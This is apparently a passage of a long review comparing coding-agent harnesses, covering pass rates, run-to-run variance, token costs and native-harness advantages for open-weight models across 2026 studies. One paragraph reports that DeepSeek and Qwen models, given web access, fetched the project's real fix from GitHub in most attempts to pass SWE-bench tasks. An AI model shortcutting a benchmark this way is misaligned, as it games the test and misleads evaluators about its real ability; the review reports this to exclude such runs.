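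A harness can catch exact repetition with little computation. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) computes a short fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments, compares it with the last 20 calls and detects a loop within three repetitions. This would have caught Funnel's query, whereas a check that counted only failed calls would have missed it. Some harnesses have no such limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and found 47 places where retries, tool calls or conversations between agents could continue without end. Producing 254 identical queries therefore takes both a model that repeats itself and a harness that doesn't stop it.

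### Weaker models in a larger harness

If complex harnesses overload weak models, those models should do better in simple ones. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, ranging from weak to strong, in both the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the larger OpenCode.

On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of real software issues, the result was the opposite for Qwen. The weakest model, Qwen3-Max, gained about 6 points from OpenCode, and the strongest, Qwen3.7-Max, gained 2.7. The difference between those gains is about ten tasks, so chance may account for part of it.

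The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern, with the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, gaining little from OpenCode and DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 gaining more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be capable enough to use a complex harness, and that a very strong model no longer needs one. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, so it seems to have stopped before making much use of the extra tools.

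On open-ended work, OpenCode helped the stronger models more. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. Only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode on this benchmark. In GitTaskBench, an agent has to work out how to use an existing repository for a practical job. Qwen models began to benefit with Qwen3.6-Max, and DeepSeek models with DeepSeek-V3.1. The samples were small, at 70 and 54 tasks.

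Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task. Repairing an issue follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few files, and models may have been trained specifically for it. In an open-ended task, the model has to plan its own approach, and extra tools help little if it can't decide when to use them.

The team ran all the models with thinking turned off. Thinking could help a model choose among tools, so with it on, weaker models might benefit from OpenCode on open-ended work. The thresholds could therefore fall at quite different models in normal use. The DeepSeek results bear more directly on open-weight models than the Qwen results do. The team describes both families as open-weight, but Wen and colleagues list Qwen3.6-Plus as proprietary.

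### Which parts of the harness help

To find out where the benefit comes from, Hu and colleagues added five features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They called the result NanoHarness and tested it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model from each family. The table shows the change in points from plain mini-SWE-agent, which scored 42.88 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.14 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

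| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All features together | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

A written task list helped both models slightly. Guides that the model could load when needed helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than Qwen3.7-Max. General-purpose sub-agents, for jobs such as "architecture design", lowered both models' scores, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 83% more tool calls with them. The successful sub-agents had narrower jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. In one task, mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while NanoHarness ran it 43 times and passed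 68%.

Hu and colleagues blame the harm from compression on lost details, such as requirements the model needed later. The runs also became much shorter, falling from 142 steps to 54 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the model may have lost track of how much work remained. But the experiment tested only two models, both strong, so it can't show which features help a weak one.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included a weaker model in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a harness whose parts they could switch on and off and tested it in 176 settings. The models were NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified in percent. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the full harness.

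| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Bash instead of predefined tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6* | 10.2* |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4* |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4* |

When planning is on, the harness asks the model for a written plan at the start and shows it the plan again at every turn. This nearly doubled the 30B model's pass rate. Without planning, that model's median run lasted 5 turns instead of 40, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited anything. Planning appears to have helped mainly by keeping the model from stopping early. It made little difference to the pass rates of the two strongest models, but they checked their finished work less and cost about 30% less to run.

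The predefined tools also helped the 30B model greatly, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its weakness with bash. In their logs, however, the model with only bash available kept calling tools that it had learned in training and that the harness no longer offered. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, the same failure as gpt-oss calling `apply_patch` in mini-SWE-agent. These calls explain at least part of the low score, so it is weaker evidence that the model is bad at writing shell commands than it first seems.

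Mistral Medium 3.5 shows that a model can be strong overall and still depend on predefined tools. It had the highest score in the full harness, but it lost 23.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with bash alone, and about a third of those runs ended without an edit. The bash setting removed automatic error checks after edits, so the missing tools may not explain the whole loss. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in the shell, the model gained 6.7 points with bash alone. That gain amounts to only six tasks, and Fan and colleagues ran each task once.

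The harness's handling of long histories mattered most when the context window was small. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and no compaction, the 550B model solved 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, fewer than the 30B model's 9.4%. With compaction, the 550B model solved between 51.4% and 58.4%. A very capable model can therefore score poorly if the server sets a low context limit and the harness never compacts. At 128,000 tokens, compaction made little difference to the 30B model, but the 550B model still gained between 5.4 and 7.6 points. Compression probably hurt performance in NanoHarness because most of those histories would have fitted without it.

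### When structure becomes a burden

For ordinary issue repair, more structure usually helps a weak model. Hu's and Fan's results support this, as do Thangarajah's tests, in which the untuned Qwen3-32B did far better in the three larger harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent. A small harness requires a lot of the model, which has to build every action out of shell commands and decide for itself when the work is done.

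Structure seems to help when the model doesn't have to manage it. A familiar editing tool saves the model from composing a complicated command, and repeating the plan every turn reminds it that the work isn't finished. But the model has to decide when to use sub-agents and optional guides, and a weak model may decide badly.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) found a clear case of overload outside coding. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.233 on a question-answering test with tools alone and 0.177 when the researchers also gave it planning, memory and other aids. A model with 70 billion parameters scored higher when they added aids to the tools, but it did better with the best selection (0.441) than with the full set (0.372).

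The evidence therefore supports the view that some models cannot meet a harness's demands in long sessions and open-ended work, where weaker models fall further behind. Recommending a bare harness as the cure is mostly a mistake. The experiments do not show how much harm long instructions do by themselves, because none of them varied instruction length while keeping the tools the same.

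## The case that harness choice changes cost more than success

Most comparisons between harnesses run each model once in each harness. Liu and Han object that this can't separate the effect of a harness from the variation between repeated runs in the same harness. They measured both in *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* and found that the choice of harness mainly affects how many tokens a model uses. On this view, a model solves about as many tasks in one established harness as in another, but the cost differs.

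### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models in two small harnesses at two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of a combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness solved 21.4% of the tasks in one run and 26.4% in another.

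The scores varied even at temperature 0 because servers process requests in parallel and in changing batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic behind each token. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

Pass rates hide most of the variation in which tasks get solved. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* compares two runs of Qwen3.7 Max in mini-SWE-agent that scored 70.6% and 72.8%. The scores differ by only 11 tasks out of 500, but the runs had different outcomes on 53 tasks. Of those 53, the higher-scoring run must have solved 32 and the other run 21.

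Liu and Han call each such change a flip. If b tasks pass only in the first run and c tasks pass only in the second, out of n tasks:

flip rate = (b + c) / n

difference in pass rate = (b − c) / n

### Swapping the harness or running it again

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model at least once. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study with five models. The current version adds DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5.

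Liu and Han divided SWE-bench Verified into two sets. The first contains the 45 tasks that the benchmark's annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, where a harness might matter most. The second contains 447 others, of which 445 can be scored. They dropped the remaining eight because the tests for those tasks need a public web service. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the larger set.

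The agents had no web access. In early runs that allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's real fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, and almost all of those attempts passed. Liu and Han discarded these runs.

The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved in each run. An asterisk marks a run missing one or two tasks.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
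|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19* and 20 | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 and 23 | 22 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 and 19 | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 | 38 |

No harness consistently did best. Averaged over the seven models, the three harnesses' scores are within 1.5 points of each other. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second. Liu and Han also tried DeepSeek's own harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it solved 21 tasks, within the range of the others.

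Rerunning the same harness changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the hard tasks. Swapping the harness also changed the outcome on 13%, while swapping the model changed it on 26%. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's outcomes changed on 6% to 8% of tasks in a rerun and 7% to 8% after a harness swap.

Equal flip rates don't prove that the harnesses are equally good. Six flips among 45 tasks leave the score unchanged if they split three and three, but move it by 13 points if they all go the same way. Liu and Han therefore also checked whether the same harness keeps solving tasks that another fails. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of the two runs. The same harness solved it both times in five cases, and a different one did in each run in the other seven, so there is no sign of tasks that suit one harness. When they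 compared the two models in the same harness, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases. That looks more consistent, but with so few cases it could also be chance.

Swapping the harness also had little effect on which files the agents edited. Liu and Han scored the overlap between the source files changed in two attempts at a hard task, with 1 meaning identical sets. The average was 0.80 for a rerun, 0.79 after a harness swap and 0.74 after a model swap. Most of these bugs need a change to only one file, which keeps all three figures high.

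### What 45 tasks can show

The hard tasks are too few to settle the question for any single model. If two runs disagree on 13% of 45 tasks, they disagree on about six. Only those six help tell the harnesses apart, because on the rest both runs pass or both fail.

Suppose the two harnesses are equally good. Each of the six tasks is then as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that all six favour the same harness is:

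2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

If two harnesses get different results on six tasks and one harness wins all six, the p-value is 0.03, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If it wins five and loses one, the p-value rises to 0.22. If they differ on only five tasks, winning all five gives 0.06. A significant lead therefore requires at least six tasks on which the harnesses differ. Liu and Han calculate that a real difference of 13 points would be detected only about half the time.

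So the lack of significant differences on the hard tasks is weak evidence that harnesses don't matter. The other 445 tasks provide much better evidence, because a difference of about 5 points would show up there four times in five. The table gives the differences in points, with 90% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the first harness solved more tasks.

| Model | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code − OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode |
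|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

In eight of the 12 comparisons, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a larger difference is unlikely. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code's preamble is about 20 times as long. The interval for that average excludes a difference of more than 2 points.

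These results also show that a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, a statistically significant lead even after correction for multiple comparisons. Across both runs, its lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ran twice in each harness on two benchmarks outside software repair. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second.

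Changes inside one harness made little difference to how many tasks a strong model solved. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks in ordinary Claude Code. It solved 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 in a Claude Code release from a year earlier. The old release cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it did not turn on extended thinking by default.

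### The exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, which is too large a gap for ordinary variation. Liu and Han ran that set only once per harness with this model, so their clearest case lacks the rerun they recommend. But OpenCode also trailed Claude Code by 8.9 points over two runs on the hard tasks, so the deficit is probably real.

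The likely cause is the cut-off replies described earlier. OpenCode caps a reply at 32,000 tokens. In 34 attempts the last reply hit the cap while the model was still reasoning, and 32 of those attempts left the project's files untouched. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model never wrote a reply longer than 13,000 tokens. If we leave out the tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost its attempt, the gap between OpenCode and Claude Code falls from 7.9 to 3.4 points, and the gap between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent falls from 9.2 to 4.6.

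Attempts to fix the fault gave less clear results. Liu and Han took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed in this way and reran them with and without the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. OpenCode solved 63.4% with the message and 58.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Unmodified OpenCode had failed all of these tasks the first time, so the model evidently runs over the cap on different tasks in different runs. In another test, raising the cap to 131,000 tokens increased successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The cap probably makes OpenCode fail some tasks, but these tests don't show that it explains the whole gap.

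OpenCode did best with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It solved 27 of the hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points (90% interval 7 to 23). Luck probably exaggerates this lead, since it is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, and on the larger set it is under 2 points. Still, how OpenCode compares with the other harnesses varies from model to model more than chance would suggest. The five-model version that Dickson describes showed OpenCode's loss but no clear gain from any harness.

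Turning off thinking also affected the harnesses differently. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 11 points on the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent but gained 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses, though those gains may be chance. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode helped Qwen models repair issues, but they ran all their models with thinking off. Some of that benefit may therefore have come from turning thinking off, which seems to put mini-SWE-agent at a disadvantage.

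A visible harness failure doesn't always change whether a task gets solved. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the model's context window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other two harnesses shorten the history and rarely overflowed it, but between them they solved only three of those 11 tasks. The model would have failed most of the 11 anyway.

### Where the extra tokens come from

Differences in cost also depend on the model. The table shows the average cost per attempt, with two numbers where Liu and Han list the runs separately. Costs are in yuan, except those for Claude Opus 5.5, which are in dollars.

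| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.81 and 2.09 | 0.97 and 1.06 | 0.56 and 0.52 | 3.2 and 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.86 and 2.42 | 4.13 and 3.20 | 2.41 and 1.63 | 1.7 and 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
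| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

Each model call sends the preamble and the whole history again. OpenCode's preamble is about 7,000 tokens long, between Claude Code's 16,600 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. If the first call sends P tokens, each step adds g tokens to the history, and the agent takes N steps without compaction, the total input is roughly:

N × P + g × N(N − 1) / 2

The cost of the preamble grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the cost of the history grows with the square of that number. In a long session, a few dozen extra steps can therefore cost more than a long preamble.

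This happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In Claude Code, the first call was about 17,000 tokens, and the model averaged 104 steps, each adding about 1,300 tokens. In mini-SWE-agent, the first call was about 1,400 tokens, and the model averaged 141 steps, each adding about 1,040 tokens. The formula gives 8.8 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.4 million for mini-SWE-agent. The estimate is rough because it treats every attempt as average, but it agrees with Liu and Han's finding that the harness with the shortest preamble used the most tokens.

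With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took a similar number of steps, 88 and 80, so the size of each call affected cost more than the number of steps. Claude Code sent about 75,000 tokens per call and mini-SWE-agent about 46,000. Claude Code's longer preamble accounts for roughly half of that difference. Most of the rest is history, which in Claude Code seems to include the model's earlier reasoning, though Liu and Han inferred this from the token counts and did not observe it directly. Tool results were about the same length in all three harnesses. OpenCode was cheapest partly because it stopped after 55 steps.

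Nearly all of these input tokens are repeats that the server has already processed, and vendors discount them by different amounts. GLM's vendor charges 29% of the full price for a repeated token, and DeepSeek's charges 3%. When Liu and Han applied each vendor's prices to the other's tokens, the harnesses stayed in the same order by cost, though the size of the gaps between them changed.

Over two runs, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. It also succeeded more often in Claude Code, in 41 of 90 attempts compared with 36 in OpenCode. The 5.6-point difference is not significant, but there were too few tasks to rule out a real benefit from the extra spending.

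Higher token use can also lower the success rate if the user has a fixed budget. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the larger set. When Liu and Han counted every attempt that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the success rates were 53.5% with Claude Code, 49.2% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. These figures only illustrate the effect, because a model told about the limit might have worked differently.

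### Cost ratios in other studies

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, a far larger ratio than Liu and Han's. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 on 50 terminal tasks in those two harnesses and a third, OpenHands. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others.

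That ratio is hard to believe. Goose's reported total with Qwen is about 28,000 tokens per solved task, or about 13,000 per attempt and roughly 700 for each of its 18 turns. A harness that resends its instructions, tools and history with every call should need many times that. Goose reports only a single total, while the counts for OpenCode and OpenHands include cached tokens, so Goose's total may leave out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev list this accounting difference as a limitation but argue that the ratio holds despite it. Between OpenCode and OpenHands, whose tokens they counted the same way, the ratio is only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

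The first version of *Harness or Model?* (2026) also had a problem with token counting. It applied one harness's rule for cached tokens to all three harnesses it compared, and it based its conclusions about cost on the resulting figures. A later review found the error.

In *HarnessTax*, Pan, Yang, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. They used 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, ran each task three times, and applied one fixed price list to every harness so that pricing differences wouldn't affect the comparison. Success barely changed with the harness, but cost differed by up to five times. According to Tunguz (2026), in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*, none of 42 comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference in quality, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code.

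With 30 tasks per benchmark, only a large difference could have been statistically significant. Repeating each task three times reduces run-to-run noise but doesn't make the tasks more varied. Some models also had little room to improve. Fuentes Leone (2026) notes in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* that Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of tasks in all three harnesses. No harness could have raised its score by more than about 3 points. Kimi K3 was the only open-weight model tested, so *HarnessTax* is better evidence about cost than about why open-weight models fail.

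*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the research centre imec, tests two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, in the same three harnesses: Codex, Claude Code and Pi. The models solved between 44% and 53% of 64 tasks. Renting the GPUs for GLM-5.3-Flash cost $22.80 in Codex and about $45 in Claude Code or Pi. But one or two agents in Pi repeatedly got stuck in loops, writing gibberish until they reached a four-hour limit, and imec left those runs out of Pi's results. A user would have seen them as failures, so the published scores understate the difference a harness can make.

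Poor caching can make a model expensive to run in a harness even when the harness itself isn't wasteful. *Harbor-Index*, an agent benchmark, found that open models cost far more in Claude Code than in the Terminus-2 harness. It attributes this to a low cache hit rate when Claude Code reaches the models through OpenRouter. Better caching might remove much of that cost without changing the harness's instructions or tools.

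The broadest comparison gives less support to the claim that harness choice hardly changes success. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, from November 2026, compares 22 harness configurations, each tested with five models on 62 terminal tasks, run four times. For a given model, the most expensive harness cost between 1.8 and 5.0 times as much per task as the cheapest. The cost rankings changed with the model. Codex was the cheapest harness with GLM-5.3 but the 16th cheapest with Kimi K3.

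The harnesses' average pass rates across all five models, though, ranged from 50.6% to 61.9%. Each average covers 1,240 attempts, so variation between runs should move it by only a point or two, and some of the 11-point spread is probably a real effect of the harnesses. Runta sells environments for running agents and has an interest in such comparisons, but this result fits Liu and Han's evidence reasonably well, because three popular harnesses can be close together while some of the other 19 configurations are worse.

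### Which failures the view leaves out

Liu and Han tested models that already worked in the harnesses, and they fixed some faults before testing. OpenCode downloads its search program when first needed, which fails without a network connection, so they installed it in advance. Without this fix, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, although chance could explain a loss of that size on 45 tasks. Most users have a network connection and wouldn't encounter this fault.

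Another repair addressed a message-format problem similar to those other developers have described. Claude Code sometimes sends system messages in the middle of a conversation. Liu and Han used a proxy between Claude Code and HY4-Preview to move these messages into the preceding user message and to set the model's thinking option explicitly. They don't report how the model performed without the proxy, so we don't know how much the mismatch would have hurt its performance.

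They also left out attempts lost to infrastructure faults, but this made little difference. In the first round of runs, no configuration lost more than three attempts on either set. Attempts that ended at a step, time or output limit stayed in the results and usually counted as failures.

Liu and Han attribute some of the large gaps in other studies to poor connections between a harness and a benchmark. In one study they cite, *Claw-SWE-bench*, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, which is a good reason not to blame the harness's design. But someone whose model can't use a harness may have the same kind of connection problem, and results from well-connected harnesses don't show that such problems are rare.

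The choice of models is a more serious limit. All four models that ran on the larger set solved at least 66% of it in every harness. None was a model fine-tuned on trajectories from a single harness. Such models lost up to 29 points in tests by Thangarajah and colleagues, a result Liu and Han cite. The models didn't include gpt-oss either. The bounds of 2 to 5 points therefore can't be applied to older, weaker or more narrowly trained models.

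Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a model of the narrow kind, which its makers trained in R2E-Gym. At its recommended temperature, it solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in R2E-Gym and 31.4% in nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote and that no model could have been trained in. With ten runs in each harness, the 3-point loss is probably real, but it is far smaller than the losses Thangarajah and colleagues found.

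Devstral-2, a much larger open-weight model, had the opposite result in the same experiment. It solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a gap of nearly 29 points. Its worst of ten runs in nano-agent scored 61.8% and its best in R2E-Gym scored 37.0%, so variation between runs can't explain the gap. The experiment was designed to measure noise and can't identify the cause, which could be as simple as a faulty adapter. But it shows that a strong open-weight model can lose almost half its successes in a third-party harness, and that this result can hold across the reruns that Liu and Han ask for.

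## Whether models do best in their makers' own harnesses

If open-weight models fail in third-party harnesses because those harnesses are unfamiliar, the models should do best in their makers' own harnesses. The competing explanations have different implications for this advantage and for whether it should be larger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

If training ties a model to one harness, the model does best in whichever harness produced its training trajectories, which may not be the one its maker ships. Open-weight models would then show a larger advantage than closed models only if their makers train in fewer harnesses. If unfamiliar tools are the cause, a third-party harness that offers familiar tools should match the native one. If serving faults are the cause, the gap should shrink when every harness uses the same well-run server, and closed models should show almost no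 gap. If some models can't meet a harness's demands, the best harness should depend on how strong the model is, not on who built the harness. If harness choice mostly affects cost, native and third-party pass rates should differ by little more than repeated runs in the same harness do.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in six harnesses

DeepSeek (2026) ran the most detailed test of an open-weight model, using its own DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in five third-party harnesses and in three modes of its own DeepSeek Harness. In minimal mode, the model has only bash. In standard mode, it has 26 tools, including web search. In PTC mode, it writes short TypeScript programs that call 24 tools. DeepSeek kept the weights, sampling settings and tasks the same throughout.

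DeepSeek ran each DeepSWE task eight times and each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task three times. DeepSWE here is a software-engineering benchmark, not the model DeepSWE-preview. The table shows the pass rates in percent.

| Harness | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
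| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

DeepSeek's harness has no clear advantage over third-party harnesses on DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench. Its three modes average 70.2% on DeepSWE and 87.4% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 68.3% and 86.7% for the five third-party harnesses. These gaps of 1.9 and 0.7 points are much smaller than the differences among DeepSeek's own modes, which are about 5 points on each benchmark.

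The scores correspond more closely to the number of tools than to who built the harness. Minimal mode and mini-SWE-agent, the two set-ups with only bash, have the two highest scores on both benchmarks. If DeepSeek had left out mini-SWE-agent, Minimal mode would have led every third-party harness on DeepSWE by 2.8 to 7.1 points, which would have looked like an advantage of using DeepSeek's own harness. Fan and colleagues' largest Nemotron model also did slightly better with bash alone on SWE-bench Verified. But the scores don't rule out an effect of training, because the same pattern would appear if DeepSeek had trained its model mostly with a bash tool.

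DeepSeek made these measurements itself, and it has an interest in showing that its model works everywhere. It has less interest in showing that a free third-party harness matches its own, which makes that part of the result more credible. DeepSeek also adapted Codex's tool schemas and added search tools to Pi, so users may get different scores with those two harnesses.

DeepSeek gives no margins of error, but it tested four releases of Claude Code. Scores ranged from 68.4% to 69.8% on DeepSWE and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench. The 8.7-point spread between harnesses on DeepSWE is much wider than the 1.4-point spread between releases, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it.

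A model can therefore fall short of its published score in a third-party harness even if its maker's harness has no special advantage. DeepSeek's headline DeepSWE score of 74.2% comes from mini-SWE-agent, the harness used in the benchmark's official set-up. Someone who runs the model in OpenCode should expect about 65.5% on the same tasks. That drop of about 8.7 points is larger than the 7.3-point gap between DeepSeek's headline score and the score it lists for GLM-5.3, a competing open-weight model.

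The best harness also depends on the model's reasoning effort. All the scores in the table are for maximum effort. DeepSeek also tested lower settings in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and its own harness's Minimal mode. On DeepSWE, Minimal mode scored lowest of the three at the lowest setting, but it gained the most as effort rose and used the most extra tokens.

### An independent check

Liu and Han ran DeepSeek's harness themselves, with the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash on their 45 hard tasks. The model solved 21, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three harnesses. Six attempts ended with an error from DeepSeek's harness, though three of those had already produced a correct fix. DeepSeek's harness cost 1.04 yuan per attempt, slightly more than mini-SWE-agent, the most expensive of the other three.

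This is one run on 45 tasks, so it can't rule out a native advantage of several points. It is still useful because neither researcher works for DeepSeek and the results show no sign of the large gap we would expect if the model depended strongly on its native harness.

Liu and Han's results for the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash conflict with DeepSeek's ranking of the third-party harnesses. In DeepSeek's tests, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 5.3 on Terminal-Bench. In Liu and Han's, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks and by a little under 2 on the larger set. The tasks differed, and Liu and Han left reasoning effort at its default. A claim about which harness is best for this model therefore needs to specify the tasks and the effort setting.

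### Kimi and GLM

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested the open-weight Kimi-K2.7-Code in its maker's harness, Kimi Code CLI, and in Claude Code and OpenCode. The 36 engineering tasks, such as speeding up GPU code, had time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The model attempted each task three times in each harness. An automatic checker scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting code and an expert's solution.

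Kimi's average score in its native harness, Kimi Code CLI, was 0.055 higher than in Claude Code but only 0.009 higher than in OpenCode. Most of the 0.055 gap is therefore better described as a disadvantage of Claude Code with this model than as an advantage of the native harness.

When the researchers also compared the best of the three attempts at each task, the harnesses differed by at most 0.035 for any model. They conclude that the harness mainly affects how consistently a model reaches a good solution. The best harness for a given model could also change with the type of task. They give no margins of error for these comparisons, and a difference of 0.009 over 36 tasks could easily be chance.

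Liu and Han report that Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM, advertises a gain of 2.4 points for its own harness, ZCode, over Claude Code when both run the same Zhipu model. ZCode combines file access, a terminal, a browser and Git in one workflow, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2026).

Zhipu measured this gain itself, on a product it sells. The gain is also about half the smallest difference that Liu and Han could reliably detect with one run per harness on 445 tasks. It might be real, but it is far too small to explain why a model fails to call tools in another harness.

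Zhipu used harnesses other than ZCode for some of its published results. According to its model card, *glm 5.3*, it ran Terminal-Bench in Claude Code and DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent. So if a model's native harness is the one used for its published score, Claude Code is native for GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench, even though a competitor makes it.

### Closed models in their makers' harnesses

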